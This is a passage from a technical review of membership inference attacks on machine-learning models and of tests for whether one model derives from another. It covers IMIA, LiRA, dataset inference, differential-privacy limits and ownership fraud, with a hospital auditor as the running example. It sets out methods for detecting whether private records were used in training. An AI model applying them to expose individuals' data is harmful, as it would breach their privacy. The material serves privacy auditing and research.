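When similar data is scarce, Huang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the base model on the records under test. Some of these records are members, so the reference is not independent of the target, but the non-members among them gain from the training too. If the reference gives members a share k of the rise m and non-members a share j, the average gap between the two groups becomes (1 − k + j)m. When k and j are equal, the gap is still m, and the reference has also learned the subject.

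Their results fit this. Against a GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on news summaries, the attack reached an AUC of 0.786 with the base model as its reference. It reached 0.803 with a reference trained on all the records under test, with some reworded and no preference for likely non-members.

The full method is designed to make j larger than k. It first uses a simpler attack to estimate which records are non-members, then adds many copies of the likely non-members to the reference model's training data. Half of the copies are slightly reworded to limit how much the reference model learns about members that the first attack mistook for non-members. This raised the AUC to 0.879 and the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate to 9.8%.

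Huang and colleagues then used the true labels to leave actual members out of the copying step. Their plots show the AUC rising to about 0.96 and the share of members found rising to about a third. This is the most direct evidence here that including members in a reference model's training data hides their traces. An auditor cannot repeat this step because it requires knowing in advance which examples are members.

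Lu and colleagues object that using the test records as reference data is a strong assumption and may bias the evaluation. Each record's score also depends on the other records in the batch, so a threshold chosen on one batch may not suit another. The hospital's auditor has only one patient's record, so there is no batch of non-members to train on.

### Early checkpoints, and what the base model has seen

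When the private records were part of pre-training, the base model is the target and cannot serve as its own reference. The nearest equivalent is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier in training, ideally just before the record appeared. Jagielski and colleagues used such a checkpoint to calibrate their attack on an image classifier, but they describe an attacker with this access as a powerful adversary.

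Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, attacked Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their reference was a Pythia checkpoint saved after a single training step. It had seen almost none of the data, so k was close to zero, but it had also learned almost nothing.

Using each target's own first-step checkpoint as the reference added very little. The difference in loss had an average AUC between 0.516 and 0.535 across four model sizes, compared with 0.518 to 0.535 for the target's loss alone. Tao and Shokri's own score, which also compares the two models' probabilities for every other possible token, found 2.9% to 3.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% for loss alone. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found fewer members than loss alone.

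These results resemble those for random weights in the GPT-2-XL comparison. But no attack in the benchmark did well, probably because pre-training data is so large that a model hardly memorises most texts, so the experiment cannot show whether a later checkpoint would have helped. Tao and Shokri attacked fine-tuned models using four trained reference models and reached AUCs of up to 0.945.

Even when the target is fine-tuned, its base model is independent only of the private training and may have seen the record during pre-training. If the record was in both the pre-training and private data, the base model already shows part of the rise caused by training on it, so the auditor may miss a true member. If the record was only in the pre-training data, it affected both models, and subtracting the base model's score removes that effect. This is the right result for an auditor who wants to know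 what the hospital trained on, and Huang and colleagues give it as a reason for starting from the base model.

Pre-training may leave only faint traces in any case. Lu and colleagues attacked a Pythia model fine-tuned on medical conversations, replacing a growing share of their non-members with texts from the model's pre-training data. The attack's performance fell only slightly, even though it uses no reference model and so could not subtract these traces.

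## Do surrogates built from the target improve membership inference?

Surrogates built from the target can improve membership inference and reduce the computation it needs by about 95%, but how an attack uses them matters as much as how closely they copy the target. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where surrogates trained from random weights on the target's outputs outperformed independent shadow models. Results are weaker for attacks that fine-tune the target's own weights. One did no better than methods that need less computation, and much of another's apparent success came from test data in which members and non-members differ by date.

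### Imitative training

LiRA and similar attacks train their shadow models without using the target. Each shadow model varies with its random start and its sample of records, so the attacker needs many of them to compensate for this variation. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues instead use the target's output probabilities to train 10 pairs of surrogates. Their attack, IMIA, doesn't use the target's weights, and every pair starts from random weights.

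The attacker has a dataset of similar records, none of which are under test. The procedure for classifiers is:

1. Train a new network on the true labels (for 80 passes over the data in the case of CIFAR images) and save a copy.
2. Continue training, but now match the target's outputs on the same records. The result is an "out" model, which imitates how the target scores records it never trained on.
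3. Select the 100 records in each class on which the target has the lowest loss. Return to the copy saved in step 1 and train it on these "pivot" records, with true labels, for 20 passes. The result is an "in" model, which shows how a model scores its own members.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 10 pairs.
5. Compute the target's score s on the record under test, which is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the likeliest wrong class. Let a be the out models' average score on the same record, and b the in models' average score on pivots of the same class. The membership score is (s − a)² − (s − b)².

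If a is 2 and b is 6, a target score of 5 gives 9 − 1 = 8, which suggests a member, while a score of 3 gives 1 − 9 = −8, which suggests a non-member. Because the pivots stand in for the record under test, the hospital's auditor could train all the surrogates before knowing which patients will ask.

The loss in step 2 is

Σ wᵢ (log qᵢ − log pᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the surrogate's probability for class i and pᵢ is the target's. The correct class and the likeliest wrong class, which determine the score in step 5, get 1 + √c times the weight of the others, where c is the number of classes. That is about 4 times the weight with 10 classes and 11 times with 100.

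An earlier version of *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described step 3 differently, with the in model continuing its training from the finished out model. In the published procedure, the in models never train on the target's answers, and the target affects them only through the choice of pivots. Choosing the pivots at random made little difference on handwritten digits, where the share of members found fell from 1.86% to 1.79%. If the published description is right, nearly all the benefit of using the target comes from the out models. But both versions report the same main results, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

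### Does lower variance help?

The earlier version justifies imitation with the law of total variance. Let z be a surrogate's score for a record and o the target's outputs on the attacker's data. Then

Var(z) = E[Var(z | o)] + Var(E[z | o]).

The last term cannot be negative, so E[Var(z | o)] is at most Var(z). Surrogates that agree with the target's known outputs therefore vary less, on average, than surrogates in general. Du and colleagues conclude that an attack that properly uses those outputs should succeed more often.

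That only follows if the gap between members and non-members does not shrink too much. Suppose the gap and the standard deviation are both 1. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation to 0.71. If the gap stays at 1, the gap is 1.41 standard deviations wide. If it shrinks to 0.5, it is only 0.71 standard deviations wide, and the attack is worse than before.

The inequality also holds only on average over possible targets, so the variance can still rise for a particular target. It applies to surrogates drawn at random from those that fit the target's outputs, but imitation produces surrogates by a different training procedure. The published paper drops the argument and relies on experiments.

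In some of those experiments, Du and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of in and out models using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to shift, on average, to become the other. On CIFAR-10 the distance was 0.47 for imitative models and 0.06 for ordinary shadow models, and on the Texas hospital records it was 0.85 and 0.25, respectively. Imitation therefore widened the gap between the surrogates' own members and non-members. But surrogates could exaggerate the target's gap, so the attack's success rate is a better test.

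They also measured how far the target's scores fell from the surrogates' average, in units of the surrogates' standard deviation. If the surrogates describe the target well, these distances should have a standard deviation of about 1. For members on CIFAR-100, it was 1.02 with imitative models and 2.82 with shadow models. The second figure is surprising because a target trained the same way as its shadow models should have scores distributed like theirs. The target may have been unusual, or it may have been trained differently from the shadow models, which would put LiRA at a disadvantage in the comparison.

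### Results on image classifiers and hospital records

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 10,000 images were members and 10,000 were not, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 10 non-members to be labeled as members. At that rate, IMIA found about 342 members, and the next best attack, PMIA, found about 184. PMIA, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, also uses a shadow model's own training records as stand-ins for members.

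The table gives results for attackers who train their surrogates before knowing which records they will test. It shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Surrogates | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | GPU-hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's loss alone | None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 60.0% | Not reported |
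| Attack-D | 256, distilled | 0.00% | 0.00% | 59.8% | Not reported |
| SeqMIA | 10, distilled | 0.51% | 3.21% | 57.2% | Not reported |
| GLiRA | 128, distilled | 0.90% | 3.88% | 55.9% | 72.6 |
| LiRA | 256, independent | 0.94% | 2.71% | 58.1% | 142.3 |
| PMIA | 256, independent | 1.84% | 5.01% | 60.1% | 143.1 |
| IMIA | 10 imitative pairs | 3.42% | 7.32% | 61.1% | 6.7 |

Accuracy barely changed, and IMIA was only about a point better than using the target's loss alone. Its advantage is in the small group of members that an attacker can identify with confidence.

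Imitation takes less computation only because it trains fewer models. One imitative pair took about 40 minutes to train, slightly longer than one shadow model, which took about 34. An attacker could reduce computation as much by training only 10 shadow models, but the attack would be weaker. Du and colleagues varied the amount of computation on handwritten digits from the equivalent of one shadow model to 256, and imitative models did best throughout.

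IMIA needs more queries than LiRA, which only has to query the target about the record under test. IMIA also needs the target's answers on the attacker's whole dataset, so it would be less attractive against a service that limits queries or charges for them. It also works better when those answers are detailed. When the imitative models learned only from the target's predicted labels, the share of CIFAR-10 members found fell from 3.42% to 2.03%, still slightly more than PMIA found.

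The hospital's auditor would also benefit from using IMIA. On the Texas records, it found 10.6% of members in about 8 minutes of computing, while PMIA found 5.7% in over three hours.

IMIA's lead shrinks when attackers can train surrogates on the records under test, as in the full version of LiRA. In this setting, IMIA found 3.61% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.63% for the best competing attack, and 24.9% compared with 24.4% on the Texas records. The main reason to choose IMIA here is that it still used only about a twentieth of LiRA's computing time.

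Du and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the rival attacks with default settings because tuning them all would have taken too many resources. In their experiments, LiRA identified 2.60% of CIFAR-10 members using surrogates trained on the records under test, compared with 8.4% in Carlini and colleagues' experiments on a differently trained target. Comparing results within a paper is therefore more informative than comparing them across papers.

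Imitating the target makes an attack less dependent on knowing the target's architecture. IMIA performed only slightly worse when it used the wrong architecture. The drop was far smaller than in Pradhan and colleagues' tests, though their targets were fine-tuned and the mismatch was larger. Using the wrong data hurt IMIA more, and it found a noticeably smaller share of members when the target had trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker had only ImageNet pictures.

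### Why did earlier distillation attacks do worse?

Attack-D, SeqMIA and GLiRA also train surrogates on the target's outputs, yet all three found far fewer members than IMIA. The reasons differ, so these results are not clear evidence that copying the target does not help.

Attack-D, the distillation attack of Ye and colleagues, counts how many distilled models have a higher loss on the record than the target. With 256 models, the count can take only 257 values. If the target is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking for a non-member, about 0.4% of non-members get the top score, so no threshold that flags any records can limit false positives to 0.1%. Attack-R, a version with independent shadow models, also had a result of 0.00%, so the zero probably comes from the coarse score rather than from distillation.

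GLiRA is a fairer test because it is essentially LiRA with distilled models. Du and colleagues ran both on four architectures and four image datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, GLiRA found more members than LiRA in 7 of the 16 cases and fewer in 9. For one architecture on CIFAR-100, GLiRA found 7.1% of members and LiRA found 15.3%. The mixed results may be due to GLiRA using half as many surrogates, but they also fit the finding of Jagielski and colleagues that distilled models can inherit traces of their teacher's members.

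SeqMIA works differently. It records how several measures change while a student learns from the target, and gives the whole sequence to a classifier.

Du and colleagues also replaced the surrogates inside IMIA while keeping its scoring rule. On CIFAR-10, this gave:

| Surrogates used in IMIA | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow models | 1.46% |
| Standard distillation | 2.46% |
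| Imitation, all classes weighted equally | 3.14% |
| Imitation, extra weight on two classes | 3.42% |

Even standard distillation helped a lot here. Attack-D and GLiRA had no estimate of how members score, whereas IMIA gets one from its "in" models. Resemblance to the target is useful only in an attack that can also detect the effect of membership.

Most of the remaining gain came from the form of the loss rather than its class weights. Standard distillation minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights each class by the target's probability, so unlikely classes have almost no effect on it. If the target gives a wrong class a probability of 0.0001 and the surrogate gives it 0.001, this adds less than 0.001 to the divergence but 5.3 to the squared difference in logarithms. When the target is confident, IMIA's score depends heavily on such small probabilities.

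### Fine-tuning a diffusion model

Training even 10 surrogates from scratch is too expensive for the largest models. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the image generator Stable Diffusion once at $600,000. At that price, the 256 shadow models that LiRA uses would cost about $154 million.

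A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its loss is the squared error in its estimate of the noise. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes Stable Diffusion's loss differently for members and non-members. For each image, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on that image for a single step with LoRA, then divided the loss after the step by the loss before it. They did this for images of known membership to get one distribution of ratios for members and one for non-members. The attack then checks which distribution makes the ratio for a new image more probable.

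| Attack on Stable Diffusion | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Loss on the image | 1.92% ± 0.59 |
| LoRA shadow models | 2.21% ± 1.11 |
| Loss with the noise levels applied in reverse order | 2.51% ± 0.73 |

Guessing would find 1%. The fine-tuned copies did no better than attacks that only run the existing model, and they required more computation and access to the target's weights. Unlike ordinary shadow models, each copy trains on a single image and inherits everything else from the target. The experiment provides little evidence about what longer fine-tuning on a varied dataset would achieve.

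Attacks on Stable Diffusion are weak partly because it memorises little about most of its 2.3 billion training images. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 633 Pokémon pictures, the plain loss attack found 80.9% of those pictures, compared with 1.92% of the original training images. They warn that testing attacks on a fine-tuned model gives a misleading impression of the original. But the high figure may be the relevant one for an organisation that fine-tunes a generator on a few hundred private images.

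### Finding pre-training data in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned shadow models can also help an attacker identify members of a target's pre-training data. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, studied an attacker who can query only the fine-tuned model. That model may no longer have a correct label for a pre-training record. For example, a classifier fine-tuned to recognise breeds of cats and dogs has no correct label for a picture of anything else. The attack, TMI, therefore uses all the output probabilities.

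Abascal and colleagues trained 129 networks on random halves of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned each one on a new task. They treated one network as the target and the rest as shadow models, then repeated the attack with other targets. For every tested picture, a separate classifier learned to distinguish the outputs of shadow models that had pre-trained on it from the outputs of those that had not. The researchers compared this with a version of LiRA that used only the target's most probable label:

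| New task | Part fine-tuned | TMI, members found | Adapted LiRA, members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad CIFAR-100 categories | Last layer | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% of weights | 1.1% | Not reported |
| Cat and dog breeds | All weights | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Again at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker with direct access to the pre-trained model identified 15.6% of members, so fine-tuning hid many members but not all. Changing more weights and moving to a less similar task hid more members.

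These shadow models share the target's training history but not its weights, so the attacker has to repeat the pre-training many times. That took too much compute for language models. Abascal and colleagues instead fine-tuned up to 64 copies of Transformer-XL, a public model with 283 million parameters, to sort encyclopedia entries by topic. All the copies had seen the same pre-training text, so none of them had been trained without a given passage from it. The team trained a single classifier on the copies' outputs for all passages, using the public split between training and test text as labels. The classifier identified 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

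This last figure may be too high. The paper describes a classifier trained on outputs for all the tested passages and mentions no passages held back for testing. If none were held back, the classifier had already seen 64 outputs for each passage, labelled with the right answer, and may have partly recognised the passage. The attack compares each output with its nearest neighbours. It found 2.2% with about 400 neighbours and did better with 64, which is exactly the number of shadow outputs per passage.

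### The change in score after fine-tuning

A surrogate fine-tuned from the target makes a poor ordinary reference because it retains traces of the target's members. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, use such a surrogate in a different way. They fine-tune the language model on a few texts that it cannot have seen, usually texts published after its release. For the text under test, they compute

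score = perplexity before fine-tuning − perplexity after fine-tuning.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token, measures how poorly the model predicts a text. In the experiments, fine-tuning on some unseen texts greatly lowered the perplexity of others but hardly changed that of members, so a large drop suggests a non-member. The attack therefore relies on how much the perplexity of non-members falls, not on what the target memorised.

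The main test set, WikiMIA, uses descriptions of older events as members and descriptions of 2023 events as non-members. Perplexity alone gave an AUC of 0.64, and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 231 non-members raised it to 0.92. In a separate test, 100 non-members were enough to reach 0.91.

But texts about 2023 differ from older texts whether or not a model has trained on them. Zhang and colleagues note that several groups, including Duan and colleagues and Das, Zhang and Tramèr, have questioned test sets whose members and non-members may come from different distributions. The problem is especially serious for this method, since fine-tuning on events from 2023 should make any text about 2023 less surprising. Zhang and colleagues responded by repeating the test with the dates removed or changed:

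| Test texts | AUC, perplexity alone | AUC, change in perplexity | Members found at a 5% false positive rate, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Dates deleted | 0.62 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Every year replaced with 2023 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 12% |

They conclude that the method works even without a difference in distribution. They also point out that editing one word changes the probabilities of the words after it, which would weaken any attack based on those probabilities. Both points have some merit, but changing the year does not remove other signs of a text's date, such as the people and events it mentions. Even 0.71 may therefore overstate how well the method detects membership.

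Another of their results supports this suspicion. When they added 262 members to the 231 non-members used for fine-tuning, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.68. If non-members improved only because the model had never seen them, the added members should have lowered the AUC less. The fall makes more sense if fine-tuning mostly teaches the model what the fine-tuning texts have in common, because a mixed set teaches it about both groups.

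The most informative test used the Pile, a large text collection on which the Pythia models trained. The members came from its training portion and the non-members from its validation portion, so the two groups should not differ systematically by date. Across 20 parts of the Pile, the average AUC for a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.503 to 0.625. Four parts account for much of the increase, and without them the average rose only from 0.518 to 0.577. In one of the four, the Ubuntu chat logs, perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.282. A figure so far below 0.5 suggests that, even with this split, the tested members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to training.

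The fine-tuning texts also have to resemble the texts being tested. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia events and tested on research papers, the AUC was 0.52, down from 0.68 with perplexity alone. The method may help an auditor who has recent, closely matched texts and can fine-tune the target, but it is still far from reliably identifying individual texts in pre-training data when members and non-members are comparable.

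### Choosing an attack for a fine-tuned classifier

Bai and colleagues compared eight attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers, and LiRA was the strongest in most tests. Their comparison did not include IMIA, and IMIA's published results do not cover fine-tuned targets.

One of the alternatives, Trajectory-MIA, also builds surrogates from the target. It trains a single shadow model, distils both that model and the target into students, and records the loss on each example as the students learn. A classifier then uses patterns in these losses to identify members. Trajectory-MIA and another attack, RMIA, were meant to need less computation than LiRA, but Bai and colleagues found that their success depended on settings such as the size of the distillation set.

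Most of the attacks became weaker as the number of training examples per class grew. The exception was the Inverse Hessian Attack, which beat LiRA on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes, when the target had trained on a lot of data. This attack uses the target's weights and every training record except the one under test, so the hospital could run it on its own classifier but an outside auditor could not.

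IMIA's main advantage, that it needs little compute, also matters less for some fine-tuned classifiers. If the owner trained only a new last layer, each shadow model needs only a new last layer too, so training a hundred of them may be quite manageable. Until someone compares the two attacks on such targets, LiRA is the safer choice for an auditor with enough compute to run it.

### The limit set by differential privacy

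Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a trained model, and therefore how well any attack can detect that record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

Now let X contain the patient's record and X′ not, and let E be the set of models for which the attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate for this patient, and the one on the right is the false positive rate. So

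true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

This holds for every surrogate the attacker could build. A surrogate distilled or fine-tuned from the target depends on the patient's record only through the target, so building it is just one step in deciding whether the target belongs to E. Even white-box access makes no difference. With δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

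| ε | Largest possible share of members found |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit |

The guarantee covers a single training record, so if a patient contributed three records, ε effectively triples, and the limit for ε = 0.5 rises to about 0.45%.

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each record on a training step and then adds noise. Du and colleagues tested IMIA against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way:

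| Training | ε | Classifier's accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.4% | 3.42% |
| Cap only | Infinite | 81.5% | 1.57% |
| Cap and little noise | Over 1,000 | 49.8% | 0.32% |
| Cap and more noise | 31 | 37.6% | 0.15% |
| Cap and most noise | 4 | 32.1% | 0.12% |

At ε = 4, the attack was close to guessing and far below the theoretical limit of 5.5%. An ε of 31 also stopped most of the attack, although it gives no useful formal guarantee at this false positive rate. But the classifiers lost most of their accuracy, and a classifier that is right only a third of the time has probably learned little about any individual image.

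Owners often reduce this loss of accuracy by starting from a public pre-trained model and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. That protects the fine-tuning records but not the pre-training records. Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of their CIFAR-100 networks with ε = 0.5, and TMI still found 3.3% of the pre-training members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 20 times the limit that would apply if the guarantee covered those records.

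## Can an owner tell a derived model from an independent one?

An owner who can inspect a suspect model's weights can usually tell whether it shares an origin with the owner's model. The suspect's answers alone provide weaker evidence, and this evidence is weakest when the suspect only learned from answers given by the owner's model.

Owners look for the same traces that make a model a poor reference. A fine-tuned surrogate keeps part of the members' rise in score, which is evidence of where the surrogate came from.

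A builder can derive a surrogate from a target's weights, by fine-tuning the target or reusing parts of it, or from its outputs, by training a model on the target's answers, whatever weights that model started from.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the weights of two models are statistically independent. The test can detect when one model descends from another's weights. It treats only the initial weights as random, so by design it counts two models with separate random starts as independent, even if they trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs.

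It relies on the fact that reordering hidden units does not change a network's outputs. Random initialisation favours no position, and the usual optimisers treat all positions alike. Training could therefore just as easily have produced the same network with its units in any other order. This gives a p-value without any retraining:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two sets of weights, such as the distance between them with its sign reversed.
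2. Compute it for the two models as they are.
3. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, compute the similarity again, and repeat this T times.
4. If the models are independent, the original order is just one more random order, so its similarity is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 values. The p-value is the share of those values at least as high as the original.

If one model was fine-tuned from the other, each unit in one still corresponds to the unit in the same position in the other. Shuffling one model's units destroys this correspondence, so the original order gives the highest similarity. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

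Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of the test, which pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the p-value can be calculated from a known distribution without shuffling. Even with only ten hidden units, the chance that every unit is paired with the one in the same position is 1 in 3.6 million. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, and the test combines the evidence from all layers.

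They applied these tests to 21 public models that share the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The faster version gave a negligible p-value for every related pair, often too small to store as a standard 64-bit number. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B.

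To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the initial weights and data order. At four points in training, the p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, as they should for independent models.

The guarantee against false accusation holds for any suspect model, provided the owner trained their own model in the ordinary way. The test can still miss a derived model if someone deliberately altered its weights or architecture after fine-tuning. A second test for such cases aligns the hidden units of the two models, then checks whether two separate sets of internal signals give the same alignment. Its output is not a proven p-value, but the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 over 141 independent pairs and were close to zero for every related pair. The second test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B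 the developer had reused in Llama 3.2-3B.

### Parents and siblings

A low p-value does not show how two models are related. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot determine whether a model was fine-tuned from the target or only shares an ancestor with it. The null hypothesis is also symmetric, so rejecting it does not show which model came first.

This is a serious limitation for owners who built on a public model. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its classifier from a public base model and a competitor fine-tuned the same base model on its own records. The test would correctly report that the two classifiers are related, although the competitor never had access to the hospital's. For the four kinds of starting weights, the expected results are:

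| Suspect's starting weights | Expected result | Does the suspect descend from the target? |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own | Related | Yes |
| The target's base model | Related | Only if it trained on the target's answers |
| An unrelated pre-trained model | Independent | Only if it trained on the target's answers |
| Random | Independent | Only if it trained on the target's answers |

Weight tests therefore work best for a developer who trained a model from scratch. The hospital would need to show that the changes from its fine-tuning also appear in the suspect model, and these tests check a different hypothesis.

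### Why similar answers prove little

An owner who cannot see the suspect's weights might compare its answers with the target's. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are. Here are their results for eight models compared with Llama 2, from the most similar to the least:

| Model | Related to Llama 2 through weights? | Logarithm of the divergence |
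|---|---|---|
| Llama (first version) | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 |

No similarity threshold separates the related models from the independent ones, and the model most similar to Llama 2 is independent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

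Language models learn to predict much the same text, so good ones give similar probabilities whether or not they share weights. Fine-tuning on code or mathematics also makes a derived model's probabilities less like its parent's. Both effects make it hard to tell derived models from independent ones by comparing outputs. Classifiers have the same problem, and even shared mistakes can come from a public model that both were built from.

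### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the random order in which the owner's model went through its training data, which an independent model cannot reproduce. Models retain recent training examples better than early ones, so a suspect model derived from the owner's should give slightly higher probabilities to texts that the owner's model trained on late.

Their null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the owner's randomised training run. The owner takes a sample of training texts, obtains the suspect's log-probability for each, and computes the rank correlation ρ between those values and the texts' positions in the training order. If the owner shuffled the data and the suspect is independent, any correlation is due to chance. With n texts, the test statistic is

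t = ρ √[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)].

A very weak correlation is enough when n is large. If ρ is 0.02 and n is 100,000, t is 6.3. An independent model would reach that value about once in 8 billion tests. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probabilities, as in membership inference, makes the test more sensitive.

The test remains reliable even if an independent model trained on all of the owner's texts, because that model saw them in a different order. In experiments on more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

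Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two methods for an owner who cannot query the suspect model and has only text it produced. The first looks for phrases in that text that overlap with different parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. The second repeats the last part of the owner's training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with these retrained copies. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to do the retraining.

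In principle, the order of the data could also separate a child from a sibling. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the test applies to any single phase of training in which the developer shuffled the data. The hospital could therefore use the order of its private fine-tuning records, which would have had no influence on a competitor's model built from the same public base. But the hospital has far fewer records than a language model's pre-training set. With 10,000 records and the same ρ of 0.02, t is only 2, and about one independent model in 44 would score at least that high by chance. The main experiments also cover models that inherit weights, so they do not show that a model trained only on another model's answers would retain enough of the order to detect.

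### Testing for the owner's records

Dataset inference can, in principle, detect a model derived by either route. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) starts from the idea that every copy of a model contains some information about the records the original was trained on. The owner knows those records and can test whether the suspect model behaves differently on them than on other records.

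This is membership inference with the roles reversed, and the owner has the easier task because it can pool many records, while an auditor must decide about one patient. Suppose that membership raises a record's score by only 0.2 standard deviations. A test on one record would be right about 54% of the time. But if the owner compares the average score of 1,000 training records with that of 1,000 others, the expected difference is 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 250,000 tests.

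For classifiers, Maini and colleagues measure how far each record lies from the suspect's decision boundary. They add increasing amounts of noise to the record in a random direction until the predicted label changes. Training tends to push the records a model was trained on away from the boundary, so changing their labels should take more noise. The owner trains a small model to recognise this pattern on the target, applies it to the suspect, and tests whether its average score differs between private and public records.

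The table gives their results with only ten private records. A larger effect means stronger evidence of descent.

| Suspect | Effect, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Effect, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned from the target | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Different architecture, trained on the target's records | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
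| Trained on the target's probabilities | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Trained on the target's labels | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Independent | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

The fine-tuned copies, which were more closely tied to the target, had much clearer traces of it than the copies trained on its answers. Five passes over up to 500,000 other images did not remove the traces from the fine-tuned copies. On CIFAR-100, ten records were not enough to identify the copies trained on answers with confidence.

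As the third row shows, dataset inference would also flag a new model trained on the owner's records by someone who never used the owner's model. Maini and colleagues count this as theft, which makes sense if the records are private. But if two hospitals lawfully hold some of the same records, the test could flag one hospital's model as a copy of the other's.

It can even flag a model that trained on none of the owner's records. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the authors analyse a linear classifier trained on separate data from the same population. Its margins on the owner's records and on public ones differ by chance, and a small sample may not average this out. If the owner reveals k of m training records, and the data has D dimensions of pure noise, the probability of a false accusation is

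1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 50,000 and D = 10, this is 49% when the owner reveals ten records and still 31% with 10,000. A larger D would lower it, but in the kind of data they study, that much noise would also ruin the classifier's accuracy.

The formula assumes a rule that weighs false accusations and missed copies equally, so it overstates the risk for an owner who insists on a very low p-value. But Szyller and colleagues also report false accusations with high statistical confidence in experiments on realistic classifiers. They found that the test can miss a model trained on stolen records, too. Each of Maini and colleagues' comparisons included only one independent model, which is too few to show how often honest developers would be falsely accused.

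### Dishonest accusers

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask whether an accuser could frame the developer of an independent model in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They surveyed 16 ownership tests and attacked six, including dataset inference. In most of these tests, the accuser submits a set of inputs on which the accuser's model gives unusual answers, and a judge checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers.

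Ownership tests are open to fraud when the accuser supplies the evidence. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained on the same task, so a dishonest accuser can submit inputs on which independent models will also give the expected wrong answers. The accuser can register this evidence before the suspect model exists, so a dated record of the claim does not prevent the fraud.

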